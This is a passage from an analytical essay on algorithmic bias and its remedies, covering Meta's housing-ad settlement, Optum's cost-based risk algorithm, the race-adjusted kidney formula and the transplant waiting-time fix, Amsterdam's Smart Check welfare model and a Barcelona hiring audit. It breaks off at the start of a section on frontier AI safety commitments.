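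Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* notes that the system left out education and health care advertisements, and describes a civil rights group's lawsuit over Meta's delivery of education advertisements. Earlier outside audits had found that Meta delivered these advertisements unevenly by race, possibly in breach of anti-discrimination law. In the 2025 test, the two university advertisements were among those with a racial variance above 10 per cent when they ran normally and below 10 per cent when the researchers declared them as housing. Meta therefore had a tool that could reduce the skew in education advertisements, but had not applied it to them.

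### After June 2026

The public record has few documents from the later years of the settlement. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest covering the period to August 2024. At one report every four months, about five more should have followed by June 2026. If Guidehouse wrote them, they do not appear to be public. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* showed no filings between January 2023 and November 2025. Meta may have kept meeting its targets during that time, or the government may have stopped paying attention.

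Court supervision was due to end on 27 June 2026, and there is no public sign of an extension. Meta does not appear to have said whether it still runs the VRS. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but without the settlement Meta has no reviewer and no agreed targets.

The limits on advertisers have lasted longer. As of May 2026, Meta's *Special Ad Categories* still barred housing advertisers from choosing an audience by sex or postal code, or from finding people who resemble their customers. *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* (Farah and Jain, 2026) set out new rules for the housing category a month after the settlement's end date, so Meta had not abolished it. But these limits govern targeting, and the VRS was built to correct skew that arises in delivery. Under the new rules, Meta's automated audience tool is on by default for new housing campaigns unless the advertiser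 narrows the audience. If this lets Meta's software choose more of the audience, correcting delivery becomes more important.

Outsiders can check whether Meta still runs the system at full strength without waiting for the company to tell them. A researcher could repeat one of the paired tests for $40 by running a golf advertisement twice, once declared as housing and once undeclared. A single pair would prove little, but if the declared copies consistently reached audiences as skewed as the undeclared copies did, that would probably mean Meta had switched the system off or weakened it.

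## Removing racial bias from two health-care formulas

The researchers who tested Meta's system could see only where their advertisements went, but a team that studied a health-care algorithm could see its input data, its predictions, and the later health of the patients it ranked. This let the team work out why the algorithm favoured white patients and show how to remove most of the bias, though it is unclear whether anyone adopted the fix. An older formula for estimating kidney function had also put Black patients at a disadvantage, but American transplant hospitals had to stop using it and then had to give patients credit for the time they had lost.

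### Why predicted cost is a poor measure of illness

Many American health systems run "care management" programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score. Patients in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically, and doctors were asked to consider enrolling anyone else in the top 45 per cent.

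The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, without using race. It was fair in the sense that its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

But cost depends on how much care people receive as well as how ill they are. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work, some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat them differently. Whatever the reason, a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients averaged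 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8.

A bank could make a similar mistake if it wanted to know who would repay but ranked applicants by expected profit. Women who asked for smaller loans would rank lower, no matter how reliably they repaid.

To estimate how many places Black patients lost as a result, the researchers ran a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The increase is an upper estimate of what better software could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm would have as data in advance. The researchers also trained three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted, and their results give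 a more realistic estimate.

| What the algorithm predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs found in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses found in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, but it found fewer of the most expensive patients. An insurer that mainly wants to save money might therefore prefer to predict cost. Total cost is a doubtful target even for that insurer, because these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on services such as primary care.

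More representative data, which helped with face analysis, would not have helped here, because a larger set of records would have contained the same unequal spending. According to the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a later guide from Obermeyer's team, choosing the wrong target was by far the more common kind of bias in the algorithms they studied. Developers following a guideline to leave out race would not have caught the problem either.

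### What happened to the repair

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined health with cost, keeping the same data and training method, and the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758. But this was a test on existing records, and in 2019 the team still described a better product as a goal for a future round of development.

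The study did not name the manufacturer, but Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* identifies it as Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. New York's health and financial regulators told UnitedHealth to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study. The outcome of their inquiry does not appear to be public.

UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost". That was true, but predicting cost was also the source of the bias. The company added that hospitals should use the score alongside other information, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Omar similarly reports in *Unabashed Bias* that the manufacturer called on its customers to make sure underserved patients received effective care.

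The study's figures suggest that doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9 per cent. An industry analyst objected in Fierce Healthcare that the study covered only one medical centre. The manufacturer's replication resolves this objection for the scores, but doctors elsewhere may have made better use of them.

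The study influenced at least one other developer, the actuarial firm Milliman (2020), which tested its own risk model for racial bias with similar measures. But Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told a Senate committee that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today". He did not name them, so it is unclear whether Optum ever released the improved version. There is strong evidence that the bias could be repaired, but nothing published shows that patients benefited from the repair.

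Federal officials had begun to address such tools by then. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches* reports that the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, sent a memo to private insurers that offer Medicare plans. It said that before using an algorithm, they should make sure it does not perpetuate or worsen bias. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, welcomed the memo but said insurers needed clearer instructions about what counts as proper use.

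Under Obermeyer's proposal, which is easier to check, public programmes would pay for an algorithm only if its developer stated exactly what it predicted and tests on independent data showed that it did so accurately for each group. Obermeyer co-founded a company that offers such tests for free. The cost algorithm would have passed the accuracy test, because it predicted cost well for both races. The requirement to state the target is more useful here, because a hospital looking for its sickest patients could see that the algorithm predicted cost instead.

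### How the kidney formula delayed transplants

The kidney formula was much simpler than Optum's product. Kidneys remove a waste product called creatinine from the blood, so a high level suggests they are failing. The formula, a regression with no machine learning, converts a patient's creatinine level, age and sex into an estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR. A lower eGFR means worse kidney function.

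In 1999 researchers modified the formula to adjust Black patients' results. The adjustment gave a Black patient a higher eGFR than a non-Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, 2024). Laboratories typically reported two values, one for Black patients and one for everyone else.

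This mattered most to people who needed a transplant. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start accruing waiting time for a kidney only when their eGFR falls to 20, and more waiting time gives them higher priority.

Suppose two women of the same age have the same creatinine level, and the formula without the adjustment gives both an eGFR of 18. The white woman qualifies. One widely used version of the formula added roughly 16 per cent for Black patients, which would raise the Black woman's result to 18 × 1.16 = 20.9, too high to qualify. She has to wait until her unadjusted result falls to about 17.2. If both women's unadjusted results fall by two points a year, she starts to build up waiting time almost a year and a half after the white woman did.

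The delay added to an existing disadvantage. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that Black Americans are over three times as likely as white Americans to have kidney failure, but less likely to get a transplant.

### The case for keeping the adjustment

Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive that the adjustment came from studies that found higher creatinine levels in people who identified as Black. If Black patients do have more creatinine on average at the same level of kidney function, a formula that ignores race will tend to make their kidneys look worse than they are. A doctor might then prescribe too low a dose of a drug, or diagnose kidney disease in someone who doesn't have it. A hospital might turn away a Black volunteer who wanted to donate a kidney.

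But the evidence for the adjustment was weak, because some of the studies included few Black patients. Even a real difference in averages would be a crude guide to an individual. If a laboratory reports one value for Black patients and another for everyone else, it is unclear which applies to a patient with one Black parent. Doctors who need a more reliable figure can measure a different substance in the blood, cystatin C, instead of guessing from race.

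The cystatin C formula may not be better for every purpose. In a 2022 study reported in Medical Xpress' *How might eliminating race-based adjustments in estimates of kidney function* (2022), a new creatinine formula without race seemed to even out potential waiting time for transplants better than a formula based on cystatin C, though the researchers wanted larger studies to confirm this. An accompanying editorial called the new formula's wider consequences uncertain and predicted that it would affect fewer Black patients in decisions about dialysis and transplant referral than in other uses. Evidence about transplants therefore cannot show whether the change improved kidney care as a whole.

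For the waiting list, though, the argument against the adjustment is strong. If the formula overestimates a patient's kidney function, she may lose years of priority for a transplant she needs. An underestimate puts her on the list somewhat early, which harms the people behind her, but less severely.

### From a recommendation to a binding rule

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, the kidney specialists' professional body, set up a task force on the use of race in the formula. In 2021 the task force recommended a formula without race. The recommendation gave laboratories and hospitals a common replacement, but the two organisations could not require anyone to use it.

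The board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets policy for American transplant programmes, voted on 27 June 2022 to prohibit formulas that included race. The ban took effect a month later. It covered every transplant programme, so it did not depend on how quickly each laboratory changed its reports.

Under the ban alone, a Black patient who had joined the list late because of the old formula would have stayed behind people who had joined on time. In December 2022 the board unanimously approved a remedy, set out in OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. From 5 January 2023 each programme had a year to review its list, find Black patients who would have qualified sooner without the adjustment, and apply for the missing time on their behalf. The *Implementation notice* (2023) from UNOS, the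 non-profit organisation that ran the network, adds that programmes had to notify all their listed patients before and after the review, and to confirm in writing that they had finished.

The remedy required hospitals to consider race. A rule against using race would have prohibited both the old formula and its correction but allowed Optum's algorithm, which did not use race.

### How many patients gained time and transplants

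Six months after the policy began, more than 6,100 patients had been credited with extra waiting time, according to UNOS's *New monitoring data shows kidney policies aimed at reducing health disparities* (2023). BlackDoctor Pro's *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates* reports that the number had reached 21,119 by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years, which is large compared with the average wait of three to five years.

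Extra waiting time helps patients only if it leads to a transplant. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 transplant candidates between January 2022 and June 2025, according to HealthDay (2026). The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings immediately after the policy took effect, then levelled off. The rate for other patients did not change significantly, so a general improvement in transplantation is a less likely explanation for the rise. Transplants from living donors also did not change significantly, as one would expect if the policy worked by moving people up the waiting list for kidneys from deceased donors.

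The researchers could not assign the policy at random, and they had only a year of data from before it began, so something else may have contributed to the rise. But this is better evidence of reduced harm than exists for Meta's settlement or New York's hiring law, because the researchers counted operations that patients needed.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 7,484 of the patients who gained time had received a kidney by the end of the study. Many of them would eventually have received one without the credit, so this is not the number of additional transplants. The newspaper also quotes a commentary by the physician L. Ebony Boulware, who took the findings to suggest that the policy "did not harm individuals of other races". This is probably a little too strong, because each kidney can go to only one patient, and moving some people up the queue moves others down. The overall transplant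 rate was rising at the time, which may have hidden a small harm spread over many people. Even so, someone can accept such a harm as fair if the patients who moved up should have been ahead all along.

### Patients whom the correction missed

Fewer than one in three Black candidates gained any time. Some had lost no time, because doctors discovered their kidney disease only after their kidneys had failed and they needed dialysis. Others had lost time but could not prove it. Hospitals had to find old laboratory results, sometimes from another health system in another part of the country, and Khazanchi suspects that some hospitals had more resources for the search than others.

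*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that one hospital identified 274 Black patients as eligible for a correction.

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
| Lacked the required laboratory records | 104 |
| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
| Had left the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 successful patients gained between one month and 21 years each. Almost as many gained nothing because of missing records. Giving them a standard credit, such as the median of 1.7 years, would be an obvious improvement, though some would then receive more time than they had lost.

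The policy could not help people whose doctors never referred them for a transplant because the formula made their kidneys look too healthy to need one. Garimella told HCPLive that getting onto the list "remains the challenge".

### Which of medicine's institutions did the work

Doctors' shared aim of helping the patient, which Mittelstadt emphasises, explains little about why the adjustment was removed, because doctors had the same aim during the two decades they used it. The medical researchers who created the adjustment presumably had good intentions too. The shared aim may still have made the criticism harder to dismiss.

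The task force did more because it chose a replacement formula. Otherwise, hospitals that objected to the old formula would have had to choose their own, and patients at different hospitals might have qualified at different stages of illness. The network's rule then required every programme to change, even those that had shown no interest, and to search for patients they had harmed. A kidney patient could therefore gain two years of waiting time without ever having heard of eGFR, whereas New York's hiring law relied on complaints from applicants who might not know that software had scored them.

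Redress also depended on the eGFR formula being simple. Anyone with a patient's old creatinine result, age and sex could work out what the eGFR should have been and when the patient should have qualified. To do the same for care management, a hospital would need the manufacturer to recalculate years of scores with a different target. It would also have to decide what to offer a patient who should have had a nurse's help in 2015, since late help can't undo an emergency that the nurse might have prevented. No institution appears to have required any hospital to attempt this.

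## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare algorithm

Hospitals used the kidney formula and Optum's algorithm for years before anyone tackled their bias. Amsterdam tried to remove the bias from its welfare algorithm, Smart Check, before relying on it. The city tested the model repeatedly, took outside advice, consulted welfare recipients and published a description of the system. The model was still biased, and it was no better than the city's staff at choosing whom to investigate. Defenders of guidance can argue that Google failed to follow the advice properly when it dropped a pledge, as did New York when it neglected its audits. That argument is much less convincing for Amsterdam, because the city followed nearly all of the advice.

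### The benefits scandal and the SyRI ruling

In 2019 the public learned that the Dutch national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, recounts how Amsterdam hoped to learn from such failures, including its own former "Fraud Scorecard", which counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

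In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped another national system, SyRI, which combined personal data from many public bodies to pick out people who might be committing fraud. Six organisations, including a large trade union, had sued the state, and the court ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state had a legitimate aim in fighting welfare fraud and could use new technology to do it. But the law allowed 17 broad categories of data, and the government kept the risk model secret even from the court. Without more openness, the judges could not conclude that the intrusion was necessary. They also saw a risk that the system would link people to fraud because of their low social status or immigrant background, especially as the authorities had used it only in poor neighbourhoods.

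Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) write in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* that the ruling had little immediate effect on other systems, because the court judged SyRI on its particular circumstances and did not forbid automated fraud detection. A city could reasonably conclude that a more open system using less data would be lawful, and Amsterdam was already designing one.

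### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home unannounced, and payment may have to wait until they finish. They find nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and uncover real problems in a larger share of them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year. Because people who receive too much welfare may have to pay it back, the city also expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

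Smart Check would eventually take over the caseworker's first screening. It gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from the features, so staff could see why an application had scored highly.

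The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had labelled some of these cases "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. The cases were also unrepresentative. More than half carried the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

A random sample of applications would have been better, as Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Dutch human rights institute. If officials only have results for people they have already checked, they cannot reliably estimate a model's error rates for everyone else. But a random sample requires checking people whom officials have no reason to suspect, which some of the data professionals Weerts interviewed found hard to justify.

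The city added human safeguards. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a national list of government algorithms, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second would investigate, and a third, from another department, would make the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too readily. It assessed the risks to privacy and human rights, and its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

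Amsterdam also answered an earlier criticism by listing a welfare system publicly. In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) had complained that the city's first register covered matters such as parking control but left out welfare and policing, where AI can do the most harm. Their deeper objection was that registers can make AI in public services seem normal before anyone has settled whether a city should use it.

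### Why the measures of fairness disagreed

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on recent applications. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results for people with and without Dutch nationality. A flag is "wrong" here if the application did not need investigating.

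| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Group that fared worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

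Both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants could rightly complain. Non-Dutch applicants with sound applications were much more likely to be investigated than their Dutch counterparts. But flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken, so the city was investigating them on weaker grounds.

The measures disagree because the two groups have different base rates, meaning the share of each group whose applications deserved investigation. The percentages imply base rates of about 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent for Dutch applicants. These rates depend on the city's labels and on the cases it tested, so they do not show how often either group makes mistakes in general. For every 1,000 applicants in each group, the results were roughly as follows:

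| Applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved investigation | 597 | 470 |
| Deserved investigation and flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Needed no investigation | 403 | 530 |
| Needed no investigation but flagged | 177 | 137 |

The second and third measures in the first table count the same wrongly flagged people but divide by different totals. They are therefore linked by a simple equation:

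false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group that needed no investigation

The false positive share is 43.88% × 40.3% = 17.68% for non-Dutch applicants and 25.86% × 53.0% = 13.70% for Dutch applicants. The second factor depends on the base rate, so if the base rates differ, the two groups cannot have both the same false positive share and the same false positive rate unless the model makes no wrong flags. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to 13.70% to match the Dutch share, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would still have been 13.70% ÷ 40.3% = 34%, compared with 25.86% for Dutch applicants.

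The false discovery rate also depends on the base rate. If *p* is the base rate, *r* the false positive rate and *t* the share of deserving cases that the model flags, then:

false discovery rate = *r*(1 − *p*) / [*r*(1 − *p*) + *tp*]

If the model had been equally good at judging both groups, with the Dutch values of *r* (25.86 per cent) and *t* (44.4 per cent) for everyone, an applicant's chance of a flag would have depended on whether the application deserved one, not on nationality. But 39.6 per cent of the flags against Dutch applicants would have been wrong, compared with 28 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, because a group with a larger share of faulty applications has proportionally more people to flag correctly and fewer to flag wrongly.

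A more accurate model can narrow several gaps between the groups at once, although the equations rule out equality on every measure. A perfect model would flag nobody wrongly in either group, and only the overall share flagged would differ. Lighthouse Reports' conclusion that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another is therefore a little too strong.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It considered the false discovery rate too narrowly concerned with efficiency. There is a good case for using the false positive rate instead. Weerts explains that European law on indirect discrimination compares people in similar situations, and the false positive rate compares people who all submitted sound applications. Under the city's measure, a group with many faulty applications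 can have a low false positive share even though its blameless members run a high risk of being wrongly flagged. However, the city could calculate its measure by checking only the flagged applications, whereas to calculate the false positive rate it also had to know how many of the others were sound.

### Who got to choose

No calculation can settle which of these complaints matters most, so it was important who decided. The city had consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member group of welfare recipients, advocates and others who represent the people Smart Check would screen. Officials first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the members' input as valuable. It did improve the design, because their criticism led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age.

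But the Participation Council mainly advised the city to stop. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. That figure leaves out serious errors, which Smart Check was also meant to find. The objection still has some force, because an honest mistake is a weaker reason than fraud for examining someone's bank account. The members then withdrew from the project, and the city continued without them.

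Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported the idea. If he was right, the city was asking people how to design something they did not want built. Giving them a veto would have protected those who had most to lose, but it would also have let an unelected group decide how the city checks public spending. The elected city council was a more obvious place to decide, but its members heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said officials were informing the council, not asking it to vote.

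### The repair and the pilot

The first model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The team knew the city would cancel the project unless they corrected the bias, so they reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among cases that had not deserved it, they did the opposite. This weakened the correlation in the training data between non-Western nationality and faulty applications.

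Whether reweighting made the data more accurate depends on why caseworkers had labelled migrants' applications as suspicious more often. If they had been too quick to suspect migrants, reweighting corrected an error. But some groups may make more mistakes, for instance because Dutch is not their first language, in which case reweighting hid a real difference. Weerts points out that nobody can tell these explanations apart from the data alone.

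The repair almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure, but the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the repair widened the difference. The city missed this because it had not tested for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of a similar problem. He argued that reweighting by nationality might help migrants overall while migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, still fared badly.

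Internal tests also suggested that the new model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The city said in the public register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and chose cases better than staff did.

The pilot contradicted both claims. Over a few months in 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, this time with real consequences. Smart Check led to more investigations, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, so both biases had reversed. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still contains the city's original claims and omits the pilot's results.

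More than half the cases in the training data deserved investigation, so a threshold that suited them was too low for ordinary applicants and led to extra investigations. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could have raised the threshold.

The reversal is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality among applicants who differed from those in the training data, but the city had not reweighted by sex. Chance may have contributed to the gap between men and women. If the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of men, for example, a rate 22 per cent higher for women would be about 18 per cent. With 1,600 applicants, half of them women, that difference would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. But the city needed evidence that the model was fair, and a gap that might be due to chance did not provide it. De Koning admitted that he could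 not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate.

### When the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. The detailed accounts give this date, but Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the project in autumn 2024. The later date is almost certainly a slip, because the same sentence places the decision nearly a year after the newsroom began its reporting, which started with a records request in 2023. The register gives the system's end date as September 2023, which is probably when the city stopped using it rather than when it announced the decision.

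De Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Groot Wassink later said that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled a colleague asking whether the money could have paid for staff to contact people in person.

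### Three readings of the failure

Amsterdam wanted a model that was fairer and more effective than its caseworkers, and Smart Check was neither. Some people involved saw this as a failure of responsible AI, the set of practices the city had followed. But the city had trained the model on unrepresentative cases with doubtful labels and had set the threshold too low. Bias tests and outside experts can reveal such faults, but they can't supply the missing data. The case shows that a careful organisation can follow the standard advice and still build a bad system, though it doesn't show that every such system will be bad.

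Others can argue that responsible AI worked, because testing exposed the bias and an official with the authority to stop the project did so within months. Google's ethics researchers and Axon's board had no such authority. Amsterdam also did more to check for bias than two other welfare agencies. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

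This reading is mostly right about the decision to stop, but it is too generous about the pilot. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, argued that finding a solution requires trial and error and that "you have to pay that cost". In Amsterdam, this meant unnecessary investigations of welfare applicants, whose representatives had asked the city not to run the trial. Groot Wassink's explanation also suggests that both political pressure and the test results influenced the decision. If a benefits scandal had not recently brought down the Dutch government, an official might have looked at the same results and granted the extra 12 months.

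De Zwart thought using the algorithm was wrong in itself. In his view, the city had applied every responsible-AI tool to "fundamentally a bad idea", because officials should not use data about past behaviour to judge what citizens will do. Better test results could not remove this objection, because even a model with equal error rates for every group would single out some innocent people for resembling others who had made mistakes.

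The objection also applies to caseworkers, who rely on past experience to decide who looks suspicious. Someone who rejects all profiling has to prefer random checks, checks on everyone or hardly any checks. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which treated them equally but intruded on far more people. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. This would still be profiling, but a wrong flag might lead only to an unnecessary letter, so the same error rate would do much less harm.

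### Going back to biased caseworkers

Cancelling Smart Check was an effective remedy for the harm the system itself did. The city no longer investigates anyone because of the system's scores, and the extra investigations presumably ended with the pilot. The decision has also lasted. In March 2025 Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, ruled out using AI to evaluate applicants again.

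But the city went back to a process it knew was biased. While testing the first model, it had also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The same groups had fared worse in the pilot, so abandoning the model did not free them from the bias that led to its cancellation. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, described returning to the old process as "a bit like no decision".

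This bias also appeared outside Amsterdam. DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, checked whether students who claimed a grant for living away from home really lived away from home. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that a simple rule-based algorithm contributed to indirect discrimination in these checks between 2012 and 2023. But staff also selected students by hand and, according to Weerts, chose students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or other European origin.

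Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but postponed it several times. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, lists the existing safeguards. A second employee checks every decision on an application, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the department does not ask about religion or origin. These are sensible precautions, but none measures whether caseworkers wrongly flag one group more than another. A second employee may share the first one's assumptions, and discrimination by origin is harder to detect without data on origin.

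Complaints are unlikely to reveal the pattern either. According to the draft letter, people filed 301 complaints between 2021 and 2023 about how staff treated them, and only four complaints since 2020 mentioned discrimination in the subject line. A woman who is investigated for no good reason cannot know that caseworkers left men with similar applications alone. Smart Check's developers discovered the pattern only by comparing results for whole groups.

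The city could also reduce the harm by making investigations less frequent and less damaging, without settling which fairness measure is best. The draft letter promises lower fines and a clearer distinction between deliberate abuse and honest mistakes. But the city's freedom is limited because national law treats every failure to report required information as fraud.

### What an audit of human decisions found in Barcelona

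An August 2026 audit of a public employment agency gives some idea of what Amsterdam's postponed report would need to examine. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) studies Barcelona Activa, where analysts search a commercial platform called TalentClue for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The data contained about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022.

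Overall, men and women seemed to fare equally. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less equal:

| Jobs or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
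| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

The data also contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that group made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. An audit comparing only the candidates in the system could not have detected their absence, because it could not have calculated a selection rate for them. The agency may have failed to reach older people, or someone may have removed them from the data.

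The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no recorded attempt to fix it. The overall shortlisting rate fell from roughly 18 to 9 per cent over the same period. That fall does not fully explain the narrowing, since the gap also shrank relative to the overall rate, but more applicants per vacancy may have changed who was competing. Galdón-Clavell concludes that agencies should monitor fairness continuously. Galdón-Clavell has a commercial interest in this advice as an auditor at Eticas, which performs such audits. But Amsterdam's experience supports it, because the bias reversed between two tests of the same project.

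The Barcelona audit could not establish who or what caused the disparities. It had no data on candidates' skills or experience, and a quarter of the records did not state gender. The agency did not know how TalentClue ranked candidates, and its analysts kept no record of their search terms or their reasons for rejecting people. Amsterdam knew much more about Smart Check, whose features, scores and errors it could examine. To examine its caseworkers' decisions as closely, the city would have to record why they flag each application and what investigators then find.

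## Safety commitments at frontier AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Amsterdam could cancel Smart Check and go on paying welfare as before. A frontier AI company (one that develops the most capable general-purpose models) has more to lose by stopping, because a competitor may overtake it. Since 2023 these companies have nevertheless promised to test their models for dangers, guard them against theft and, in some circumstances, hold them back, at first without any law requiring it. In 2026 keeping some of these promises began to require significant sacrifices, so that year is a better test of them than the earlier ones.

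### From White House promises to company frameworks

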